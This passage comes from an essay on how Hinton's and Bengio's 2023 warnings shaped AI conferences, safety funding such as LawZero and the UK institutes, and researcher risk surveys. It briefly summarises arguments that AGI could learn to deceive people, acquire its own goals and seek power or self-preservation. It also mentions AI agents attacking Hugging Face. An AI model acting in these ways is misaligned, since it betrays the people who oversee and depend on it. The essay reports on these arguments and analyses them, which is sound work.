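Conferences already allowed work on extreme risks before the 2023 warnings. The ICLR 2023 call for papers, which organisers issued before the warnings, welcomed submissions "from all areas of machine learning". The ICLR 2024 call listed "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy, and interpretability" among its topics, according to the IEEE Information Theory Society's *The Twelfth International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR)*. This gave safety papers an official category, but the category also covered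 fairness and privacy and did not mention catastrophe or loss of control.

In its 2023 guidelines, ICML asked authors whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society, and it asked reviewers to take the guidelines into account. Its examples were disinformation, privacy and fairness. Authors could have raised extinction under this heading, but nothing in the examples suggested that anyone expected them to.

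New tracks are better evidence of a change. The proceedings of AAAI's January 2026 conference include a "Special Track on AI Alignment", according to dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026). A decade earlier, Yudkowsky and his coauthors presented their paper on corrigibility at a workshop of an AI conference, so an alignment track at a major conference is a meaningful change. But the term "alignment" has also become broader. One paper in the track proposes making AI decisions more explainable by finding parts of objects that people can recognise. Silva and Oduro might well have classified that paper as reliability.

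In 2024, ICML added a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new result. The track therefore suits arguments about future AI. Because it is separate from the main track, an author can get such an argument accepted without convincing reviewers that it counts as ordinary research.

The track's most prominent recent paper on alignment criticizes alignment research. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, won ICML's Outstanding Position Paper Award in July 2026, according to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026). It argues that methods for stopping a model from producing harmful text work equally well for suppressing politically inconvenient text. Ball and Hackemann cite Chinese companies that filter political content and Elon Musk's public efforts to steer the answers of his chatbot, Grok. Lazar and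 Nelson had raised a similar concern about governments in 2023. The prize suggests that alignment had become important enough for its critics to win awards, but it is weak evidence of how the judges regarded extinction risk.

### From a forum post to ICLR

The history of one paper shows how authors and a conference could adapt to each other. On 11 August 2022, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted a report on the alignment problem to an effective altruism forum. He wrote it for people who knew machine learning but not the forum's debates. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of important tasks. Ngo warned that without substantial action, AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that people would find very undesirable.

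Nineteen days later, the report became a preprint titled *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann as new coauthors. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that an AGI trained with today's methods could learn to deceive people because deception earns higher rewards, acquire goals of its own that apply far outside its training, and seek power as a means to those goals.

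The paper was rejected the first time it was submitted. According to *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a blog post about the paper, the reviewers liked it but the chair vetoed it as "too speculative". The post doesn't name the conference or date the decision, but it mentions GPT-4 and treats 2024 as the future, so it is probably from 2023. The account is second-hand, but the blogger had no obvious reason to invent it and had discussed a draft of the post with Mindermann.

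The blogger's own criticism, more specific than the chair's, was that Ngo and his coauthors had not explained why an AI's goals would become broad enough to threaten civilisation. The blogger argued that an AI could want some resources to achieve a goal without wanting unlimited power, much as a good father needs money for his children without wanting endless amounts of it.

Ngo and his coauthors revised the preprint on 1 September 2023, four weeks before the ICLR deadline, and ICLR accepted the paper for its main proceedings in 2024. An earlier abstract said that misaligned AGIs "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world", but the abstract that ICLR published has no such sentence. It describes the work as a "position paper" about "hypothetical AGI systems", says the paper will review emerging evidence, and concludes that such systems would be difficult to align and might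 appear aligned when they weren't.

Hinton and Bengio had probably made the subject more respectable between the rejection and the acceptance, but other things had also changed. Researchers had more evidence from real language models, the authors had softened their claims, and different people made the decision. The case can't show which of these changes mattered. The timing of ICLR's decision is consistent with an effect of Hinton and Bengio's warnings, but the revisions to the abstract suggest that the authors still had to present the danger cautiously.

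A leading conference accepted a paper by Ngo and colleagues to its main track that went a little beyond the proofs and experiments main tracks had published before 2023. The paper made an argument about systems that didn't exist and supported it with a review of other researchers' evidence.

### Journals and new venues

There is less evidence about journals because the two large counts leave them out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a specialised review that includes journals, examined 112 studies on safety cases, which the *Science* paper recommended that developers produce. Forty were journal articles, 35 were preprints and 31 were conference papers. The number of studies grew modestly from 2021 to 2023 and sharply from 2024.

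The Science paper came out in May 2024, so it may have encouraged some of the later studies, but it can't have inspired those from early that year. A safety case also doesn't have to concern extreme risks, since an engineer could write one for a medical device or a self-driving car.

In 2025 Nature Machine Intelligence published the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who oppose equating AI safety with preventing extinction. Like ICML's award, this shows a leading venue making room for AI safety work without endorsing its most alarming claims.

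Researchers have also started their own venues. In July 2026, Roytburg and Miller published their comparison of safety and ethics in the proceedings of one such venue, the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Such a conference gives authors a peer-reviewed outlet with sympathetic reviewers, but hiring committees in machine learning may value it less than NeurIPS or ICML.

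Another group is planning a journal for alignment research. According to the announcement, *An alignment journal coming soon*, the journal will at first favour conceptual and theoretical work, including the theory of agents and formal proofs of safety. The organisers chose this focus because researchers often told them that conferences serve such work poorly. Ten conferences accepted only eight papers on agent foundations between them in 2025, which lends some support to their complaint.

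## Did research funders pay for more of this work?

Public funders paid for more AI safety research after 2023, especially in Britain and Canada, though US policy has moved the other way. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised the largest sum, up to CAN$300 million, to Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero. But private donors had already supported the subject for years, including in Bengio's own lab, and the US National Science Foundation opened its main AI safety programme two months before Hinton left Google. LawZero is the only large recipient that clearly exists because Bengio changed his mind. Hinton and Bengio had asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but safety received about 2% of the one government package where its share is easy to work out.

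### Donors came first

The field's main private funder was the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 it gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had founded under another name, despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. A year later it gave another $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*.

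In July 2017 Open Philanthropy also gave $2.4 million over four years to Bengio's institute in Montreal for technical research on risks from advanced AI. Its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) allots $1.6 million to Bengio and his co-investigators and $800,000 to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. The researchers had named these sums. Bengio thought he could usefully spend only $400,000 a year on safety, about a third of what MIRI was getting, because his lab already had plenty of money.

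Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in Bengio's students. Many of the most talented machine-learning researchers spent time in his lab before moving to other universities or companies, so a few safety projects there might spread safety research widely. Open Philanthropy let Bengio change projects as he liked, although some of its technical advisers doubted parts of his plan. It would probably not renew the grant in 2020 if he spent half or more of the money on work it found unpromising.

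The grant complicates Bengio's later account of himself. In October 2026 he wrote that he had long minimised his colleagues' warnings, yet in 2017 Open Philanthropy found "significant overlap" between his view of AI safety and its own. A commenter in the forum thread *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research* remembered him as "pretty dismissive" three years earlier, and thought that year's Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Another had heard that Krueger was behind the lab's safety work. Funders may overestimate how far the people they want to support agree with them, and $400,000 a year was small for a lab of that size. Still, Bengio was taking money to study these risks six years before he began warning the public about them.

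Funders may themselves have influenced the warnings. Open Philanthropy wanted Bengio's students to talk to safety researchers, and Bengio wrote in 2023 that reading more of the safety literature had helped change his mind. But there is no direct evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced him, and he gives much more weight to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in explaining the change.

Open Philanthropy's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* records that Mila received another CAN$295,900 in November 2021 to study whether AI could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. A later grant of $2 million over two years, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research*, raised the yearly amount for safety from $600,000 to $1 million.

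### An American programme that predates the warnings

On 27 February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the computer science research at American universities, invited proposals for a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Learning-enabled systems are machines that use machine learning, such as self-driving cars. The programme's partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to pass on to researchers.

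The first deadline for the NSF programme was 26 May 2023, less than four weeks after Hinton's departure became public and four days before the extinction statement. On 31 October NSF (2023) announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million. ExecutiveGov reported that they went to 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each. Some applicants may have added a reference to Hinton at the last minute, but the agency had designed the programme and found its partners before he spoke out. Only the second round, with a deadline in January 2024, left researchers time to plan a project in response to the warnings.

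In the programme's synopsis, NSF said it wanted systems to be "robust to extreme events" and wanted people to monitor them for "anomalous and unsafe behavior". Those words would cover both an AI agent that resists shutdown and a car that misreads a road sign in snow, so a researcher who thought talk of extinction was silly could have applied for the money. The winning projects included work on reinforcement learning and on algorithms that take safety into account.

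The programme is strong evidence that philanthropy helped the field grow independently of the warnings. The same donor had paid for safety research in Bengio's lab and helped pay for a government programme that gave the subject official standing. Some of the safety papers that conferences accepted in 2024 and 2025 probably came from grants like these and would have appeared even without Hinton and Bengio's warnings.

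### Britain and Canada

The British government was quick to put public money into the most advanced AI models. It announced £100 million for a taskforce on 24 April 2023, four weeks after the pause letter that Bengio signed and a week before the news about Hinton. The government also wanted to build up Britain's own capability in the technology, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 explain the decision better than either man's warnings do. Bengio joined the taskforce's advisory board that September. The taskforce later became what is now the AI Security Institute.

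The institute does much of its own testing and gives grants to outside researchers. In May 2024 it announced £8.5 million for "systemic" safety, which means protecting the parts of society that AI affects. Its examples included deepfakes, cyberattacks and AI systems that fail unexpectedly in finance, all far less severe than extinction.

The institute's Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with £15 million, is much closer to Hinton and Bengio's worries. Canada's AI safety institute joined as a partner and contributed CAN$1 million, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. When it announced the partnership, the Government of Canada (2025) said the research should keep advanced systems transparent, predictable and responsive to human oversight, which is a fair description of preventing loss of control.

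Besides grants of up to £1 million each, the project offers investment from private funders and more computing power than academics can usually get. BetaKit puts the grant funding at CAN$1.8 million, but that is probably the limit for a single grant, since the government wrote "up to" and the two amounts match. Bengio sits on the advisory board, along with the computer scientists Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln. Advisers can affect which ideas the project favours, but nothing suggests that he started it.

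Bengio had a bigger role in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious and risky research. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would use a mathematical model of the world to check an AI's proposed actions and allow only those it could prove were safe enough. Bengio's guardrail serves the same purpose but estimates a probability instead of seeking a proof. He co-wrote a paper on the general approach with Dalrymple, Russell and others in May 2024 and became the programme's scientific director that August.

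By then, ARIA had already chosen the subject and begun inviting proposals. Dalrymple had published an early version of his plan on the AI Alignment Forum in December 2022, before Hinton or Bengio spoke out. Bengio made the programme more respectable and presumably improved the research, but the plan had reached a public funder without his help.

Canada announced CAN$50 million for AI safety in April 2024 (Rutka, 2024, *Federal government announces support for AI priorities*). The money went to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched that November. The institute runs part of its research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that supported Hinton's and Bengio's work on neural networks when they were still unfashionable. The government chooses some of the institute's other research projects itself.

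In CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), the heads of two organisations with close ties to Hinton and Bengio welcomed the launch without mentioning extinction. The head of the Vector Institute in Toronto, which Hinton helped to found, hoped for AI that people can trust and that is "aligned with human values". The head of Mila, which Bengio founded, said many of its researchers were already working on the new safety institute's subjects.

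The timing makes it more plausible that the warnings influenced funding in Canada than in Britain. By April 2024, Canada's two most famous AI researchers had been warning of extinction risk for a year, and Bengio was leading the international report. But Britain and the United States had announced their own AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Canada may have been following their example.

### How LawZero got its money

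Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025. LawZero (2025) named "loss of human control" among the dangers it hoped to reduce, alongside algorithmic bias and deliberate misuse. Bengio called the organisation "the result of the new scientific direction I undertook in 2023", so it is the clearest case of funding that followed from his change of mind.

Reports differ on how much money LawZero started with. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) gives $30 million, and The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* specifies US dollars. Be Giant gives $40 million without naming the currency. US$30 million was then worth about CAN$41 million, so Be Giant's figure is almost certainly the same sum in Canadian dollars.

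LawZero's first donors were the Future of Life Institute, Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences (one of former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's charities) and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* links many of them to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on existential risk, so Bengio had turned to people who already agreed with him.

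Bengio's reputation probably got LawZero its money sooner, but such donors were willing to spend about as much on safety research that he wasn't leading. FAR.AI, a safety research group not led by a Turing Award winner, also secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its principal supporters included Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, which had both backed LawZero, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Tallinn. The comparison isn't exact, because FAR.AI had been running for several years and LawZero was new. Some of what these donors gave LawZero might otherwise have gone to similar groups.

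In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero (2025) did not disclose the grant's size, which was probably around US$5 million, but put its total funding after the grant at more than US$35 million. Bill Gates had signed the extinction statement two years earlier. LawZero described the new work as useful for drug discovery as well as guardrails, which may have suited a foundation known mostly for its health programmes.

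Governments became interested in early 2026. On 14 February, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that identified LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Five days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said his government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, also reported that LawZero wanted to grow from about 30 staff to more than 200. It was reportedly discussing over CAN$100 million in funding with the government.

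The two governments announced the money at a conference in Montreal on 16 September. Most news reports put it at CAN$300 million, but LawZero (2026) said "up to" that amount, so the final figure could be lower. The full sum is about US$216 million, which explains why Bengio wrote in October that the two countries had committed "more than $200 million". It is six times what LawZero had reported raising from donors.

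*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reported that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the Canadian data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. The table compares the commitment with the earlier public programmes, using approximate exchange rates from the time of each announcement.

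| Announced | Programme or recipient | Sum | In US dollars | Bengio's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US), first awards | US$10.9 million | 10.9 million | None known |
| April 2023 | Taskforce on advanced models (UK) | £100 million | 125 million | Adviser from September 2023 |
| Early 2024 | Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | 75 million | Scientific director from August 2024 |
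| April 2024 | AI safety funding (Canada) | CAN$50 million | 37 million | None known |
| May 2024 | Systemic safety grants (UK) | £8.5 million | 11 million | None known |
| July 2025 | Alignment Project (UK and partners) | £15 million | 20 million | Adviser |
| September 2026 | LawZero (Canada and Germany) | Up to CAN$300 million | 216 million | Founder and scientific head |

### Bengio's name or the summer's incidents?

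The announcement came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which could suggest that fear prompted the governments to provide the money. LawZero encouraged this interpretation by citing "recent incidents" as evidence of the risks at the start of its release, which was reprinted in Thailand Business News' *LawZero receives a commitment of up to $300M in joint funding* (2026). The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) described broad alarm about the attack and reported that employees had resigned from major AI companies with warnings of their own.

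But the letter of intent came five months before the attack, and by February the talks were reportedly already about sums above CAN$100 million. Also that month, Canada invited Germany to be the featured country at the September conference, which gave the two governments an occasion for a joint announcement whatever happened over the summer. The incidents may have raised the amount or made it easier to defend to taxpayers, but they can't explain why the governments picked LawZero.

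Bengio's standing better explains that choice. LawZero's papers described no working Scientist AI, and the organisation was less than a year old when Canada signed the letter. In their February declaration, the governments were largely backing Bengio himself, and the Government of Canada introduced LawZero by mentioning his Turing Award, which he won for his work on deep learning. The project grew out of his warnings, but governments were willing to fund it because of his earlier career.

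National ambition also mattered, and a safety group in California with equally good ideas would have had little chance of this money. Solomon said that investing in "homegrown innovation like Scientist AI" would strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity", meaning its ability to develop and run AI without depending on foreign companies. The February declaration included LawZero in a plan for secure computing, commercialisation and less reliance on other countries' technology. A Canadian lab that buys Canadian computing and opens an office in Berlin fits that plan well.

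The grant also creates a problem for LawZero, which said at its launch that it chose to be a nonprofit partly to insulate itself from "market and government pressures". If the whole commitment arrives, two governments will have supplied about 86% of its known funding. They may never interfere, but ministers who paid for sovereign AI could reasonably ask for products. Bengio might then have to choose between delivering a useful guardrail soon and pursuing the slower programme that his safety case requires.

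### The United States moves the other way

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on safe AI. That March the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the US AI Safety Institute, sent outside partners new terms for working with it. The agency dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills sought, and asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June 2025, the day Bengio launched LawZero, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

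In April 2025, NSF began cancelling existing grants that no longer matched its priorities, singling out work on diversity and misinformation. Both subjects are closer to AI ethics than to loss of control, so the cuts probably did more harm to researchers who study discrimination than to those who study misaligned agents. The agency has also archived its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but it routinely archives old calls, and the last deadline for this one was in January 2024, a year before Trump returned to office.

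The wording changed more than the technical priorities did. In July 2025 the administration published an AI Action Plan that proposed a new research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency with help from NSF and the renamed centre. Interpretability and robustness are two of the six research areas that Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors recommended in 2023. American researchers could still seek federal money to study why a model deceives people, but they would be wise to describe the project as making AI reliable or secure.

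Trump himself became more hostile to the warnings. On 14 September 2026, two days before the LawZero announcement, he dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes", according to The Korea Times. His remark did not cancel any grants, but officials who decide what to fund very likely noticed it. On the day of the announcement, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the largest AI labs to discuss how to support the industry's efforts to control the pace of development.

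### How far from a third?

Governments and companies don't report their AI safety spending in a common way, so nobody has a reliable figure for safety's share of research money. The Science paper's estimate of 1–3% is based on publications. Canada's April 2024 announcements allow a rough calculation from funding amounts. Rutka lists CAN$50 million for safety, CAN$350 million to help businesses and others adopt AI, and CAN$2 billion for computing.

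50 / (50 + 350 + 2,000) ≈ 2.1%

The comparison is not exact, because Hinton and Bengio were talking about a share of research and development budgets, and helping a company adopt AI is not research. Safety researchers can also use some of the new computers, while some of the safety institute's work does not concern extreme risks. To make safety a third of the package without changing the other two items, Canada would have had to spend CAN$1.175 billion on it, more than 23 times as much as it did.

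If Canada pays half of the CAN$300 million for LawZero, its safety money rises to CAN$200 million and the share rises considerably, to about 7.8%. That estimate is generous because it leaves out everything else Canada has spent on AI since 2024. LawZero would also get three quarters of the safety money, so a professor elsewhere who wanted to study loss of control would not be much better off.

The demand for a third also applied to the big technology companies, whose budgets are far larger than any of these grants. The Canadian and German commitments combined would have paid for about two training runs of GPT-4. Bengio evidently doesn't think this funding is enough, since he wrote in October that LawZero has a plan to secure "billions more".

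## What did the turn do to the two men's standing and to opinion among AI researchers?

Hinton and Bengio became more famous after they went public in 2023, but their biggest prizes were for earlier work, and well-known colleagues kept arguing with them. AI researchers' estimates of the likelihood of extinction barely changed between surveys taken before and after the warnings. A November 2026 survey suggests that many have since become more worried. Few younger researchers have described their experience in public, so whether they found it safer to work on the subject is harder to tell.

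### Prizes and posts

In October 2024 Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Hinton's share was mainly for the Boltzmann machine, a network he developed with colleagues in the 1980s. It borrows a formula from statistical physics, giving every pattern x an energy E(x) and producing patterns with probability

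P(x) ∝ e^(−E(x))

The work that won Hinton the Nobel Prize trains a network by lowering the energy of patterns that resemble the data, which makes the network more likely to produce them. This has no bearing on whether AI might kill everyone. At the Nobel banquet, Hinton himself warned that nobody knew whether people could stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves. The prize gave him a bigger audience for that warning but was not an endorsement of it. LeCun, who rejects the warnings, shared the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with Hinton, Bengio and four others, so that award can't be an endorsement either.

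*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls Bengio "the most cited living scientist". His most cited publications include the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks (a method for producing realistic images) and a 2015 review of deep learning written with LeCun and Hinton. People who cite these are mostly using or describing the technology, and many may think his warnings are wrong.

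Bengio's recent posts are better evidence of how institutions regard his work on safety. Besides chairing the International AI Safety Report and co-chairing the UN's AI panel, he sits on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Seven of the committee's 14 members, including Bengio and Russell, co-wrote the 2024 Science paper. The Singapore document also draws on the International AI Safety Report. Dozens of other researchers and officials commented on it, but some of the same people wrote or steered all three texts, so any priorities the texts share may partly reflect that overlap.

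### Colleagues who disagreed

LeCun had been a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's lab in the 1980s, but he did not defer to him in 2023. Besides raising technical objections, he complained about how others might use the two men's reputations. That October he wrote on X that Hinton, Bengio and Max Tegmark were giving "ammunition" to the heads of the leading AI companies, who he said were lobbying for a ban on open AI research.

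Andrew Ng had made a related charge, that big technology companies were spreading the fear of extinction for their own benefit. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. That is a reasonable defence of his motives, even though he later put more weight on his age as a reason for leaving. It doesn't answer LeCun, because lobbyists can still use a scientist's warnings when the scientist is sincere.

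Kyunghyun Cho of New York University had worked for Bengio in Montreal and coauthored the 2014 paper on attention. In a June 2023 interview with VentureBeat, he criticised the glorification of "hero scientists" and said he was disappointed that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from other problems.

Cho had a point about expertise. Building neural networks teaches someone a lot about how the networks learn, but the risk of extinction also depends on politics, security and how people respond to early accidents. Hinton's forecasts had been poor, since in 2015 he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. But the same objection applies to LeCun, who is just as famous and confident. The three Turing Award winners are split two to one, so outsiders have to look at the arguments.

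Melanie Mitchell, who joined LeCun in the 2023 debate against Bengio and Tegmark, questioned whether AI researchers agreed with the warnings as widely as people claimed. In an April 2023 blog post, she examined a popular claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. The claim was based on a survey question that only 162 people had answered.

### Hinton and the ethics researchers

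Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, while the company said she had resigned. In 2023 Rolling Stone asked Hinton, who worked at Google when she left, about the risks the paper described. He answered that machines replacing people as the most intelligent beings was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva and Oduro quote this remark as typical of AI safety. Hinton added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention.

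Hinton had made a similar comparison in May 2023. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, replied in Fast Company that present harms can be existential for the people who suffer them. She also faulted him for not supporting Gebru and others when they took risks to criticise Google's technology.

Hinton and Whittaker were partly talking about different things. Extinction would be worse than discrimination, but people have already lost jobs and medical care because of discrimination. Comparing the worst outcomes of the two doesn't settle which one a researcher should study next. Whittaker's criticism of Hinton's silence is fair even if he is right about extinction. It also helps explain why some ethics researchers didn't welcome him as a whistleblower.

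Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in 2024. According to Silva and Oduro's summary, they argued that the safety movement grew out of a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, that inherited ideas about intelligence from eugenics. Even if that history is right, the movement's concern could still be valid. The argument also fits Hinton and Bengio less well than it fits the forums. Both men came to the subject from machine learning, and Bengio had publicly distanced himself from longtermism, though he took ideas and money from people who hadn't.

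### Did researchers' estimates change?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked researchers almost identical questions in several different years. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and got 738 responses (17%). The survey closed in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

In October 2023, after both open letters and Hinton's departure from Google, Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey with authors from six venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Bengio is among the participants who agreed to be named.

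Each person saw only some of the questions. In the table, "human-level AI" means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Chance that inability to control advanced AI causes either of these | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
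| Chance that human-level AI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5%, mean 14% (559 people) | Median 5%, mean 9% (2,704 people) |
| Society should give safety research more or much more priority | 69% | 70% |
| Russell's alignment problem is among the most important in the field | 21% | 13% |
| Year by which human-level AI has an even chance of being feasible | 2060 | 2047 |

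The medians did not move at all. For the first question, the 95% interval for the change in the mean is roughly

0.5 ± 1.96 × √(22.1²/149 + 23²/1321) ≈ 0.5 ± 3.8 percentage points

so the small 2022 sample could hide a modest rise or fall. The general question about extremely bad outcomes had much larger samples, and its mean fell. The share of people giving such outcomes at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%.

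Researchers did change their minds about timing. Their forecast for human-level AI moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Hinton and Bengio had become much more afraid when they began to expect it sooner, but most of their colleagues apparently did not. The warnings may have raised researchers' estimates of the risk while familiarity with chatbots lowered them, but the surveys can't separate the two effects.

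Support for safety research had already grown before the warnings. The share of surveyed AI researchers who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, then only to 70% in 2023. The definition of safety research was also broad and included interpretability and policy research, so a researcher could want more of it without fearing extinction.

### How reliable are these answers?

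Only 162 people answered the question about losing control because AI Impacts assigned questions at random to keep the survey short, not because the others skipped it. That is a good answer to Mitchell's objection about the number of respondents. When 661 people answered the question in 2023, the median was again 10%.

The second question in the table should get a lower number than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, but it got a higher median in both years. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be noise, but the larger 2023 samples make it more likely that the wording affected the answers. Grace and colleagues cite another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. A median of 5% is best read as "unlikely, but worth worrying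 about".

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a different criticism, that the survey was biased towards alarm. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was among those who questioned the survey, which the article connected to effective altruism's interest in existential risk. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results would exaggerate the field's concern.

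Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". She also checked the answers of people who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that the headline figure did not come from committed safety researchers, although people who have barely considered a question may choose a small round number. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their coauthors later published the survey in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research.

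These problems affect the estimates of the level of risk more than the comparison between 2022 and 2023. The wording stayed the same and the response rates were similar, so most biases should have affected both years. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but the NeurIPS and ICML authors in it answered much like everyone else.

### What researchers worry about most

The field gave a very different impression when researchers were asked to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) put that question to thousands of researchers in summer 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Overall, 87% said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

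O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to put probabilities on catastrophe, which they think hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other concerns. Grace in turn criticises the response rate of the O'Donovan survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people in the final analysis were 4.3% of the 99,516 invited.

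The two results are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already common. Together, the surveys suggest that most researchers considered extinction possible but very few made it their main concern. O'Donovan and colleagues have no earlier survey to compare with, so it is impossible to tell from their 3% whether the warnings had any effect.

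In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, two thirds of them academics. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, so sorting researchers into believers and sceptics can be misleading.

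Some 63% of Field's respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the term. This idea, that different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals, is the argument behind the warnings. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Even so, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

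There is only weak evidence for Field's suggestion that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

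Field also ran a small experiment that bears on whether eminent scientists can change their colleagues' minds. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts: an excerpt by Russell, an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article about AI. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but opinions hardly changed after any of the texts. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed small or moderate effects. Reading a text for a few minutes is also a poor test of how hearing Hinton and Bengio's warnings for years affects opinion.

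Researchers were closer to LeCun on whether scaling up existing methods would produce human-level general AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the main professional association for AI, in which 76% thought this was unlikely. In Field's survey, only 27% thought existing approaches could produce it. Both surveys came before the advances of 2026.

The newest survey suggests that opinion has changed. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower and 38% chose faster. These were different questions put to different people, so the gap doesn't measure the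 change precisely. If opinion did move that far, the warnings of 2023 can't fully explain it, because researchers had by then seen three more years of progress, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Was it safer for less senior researchers?

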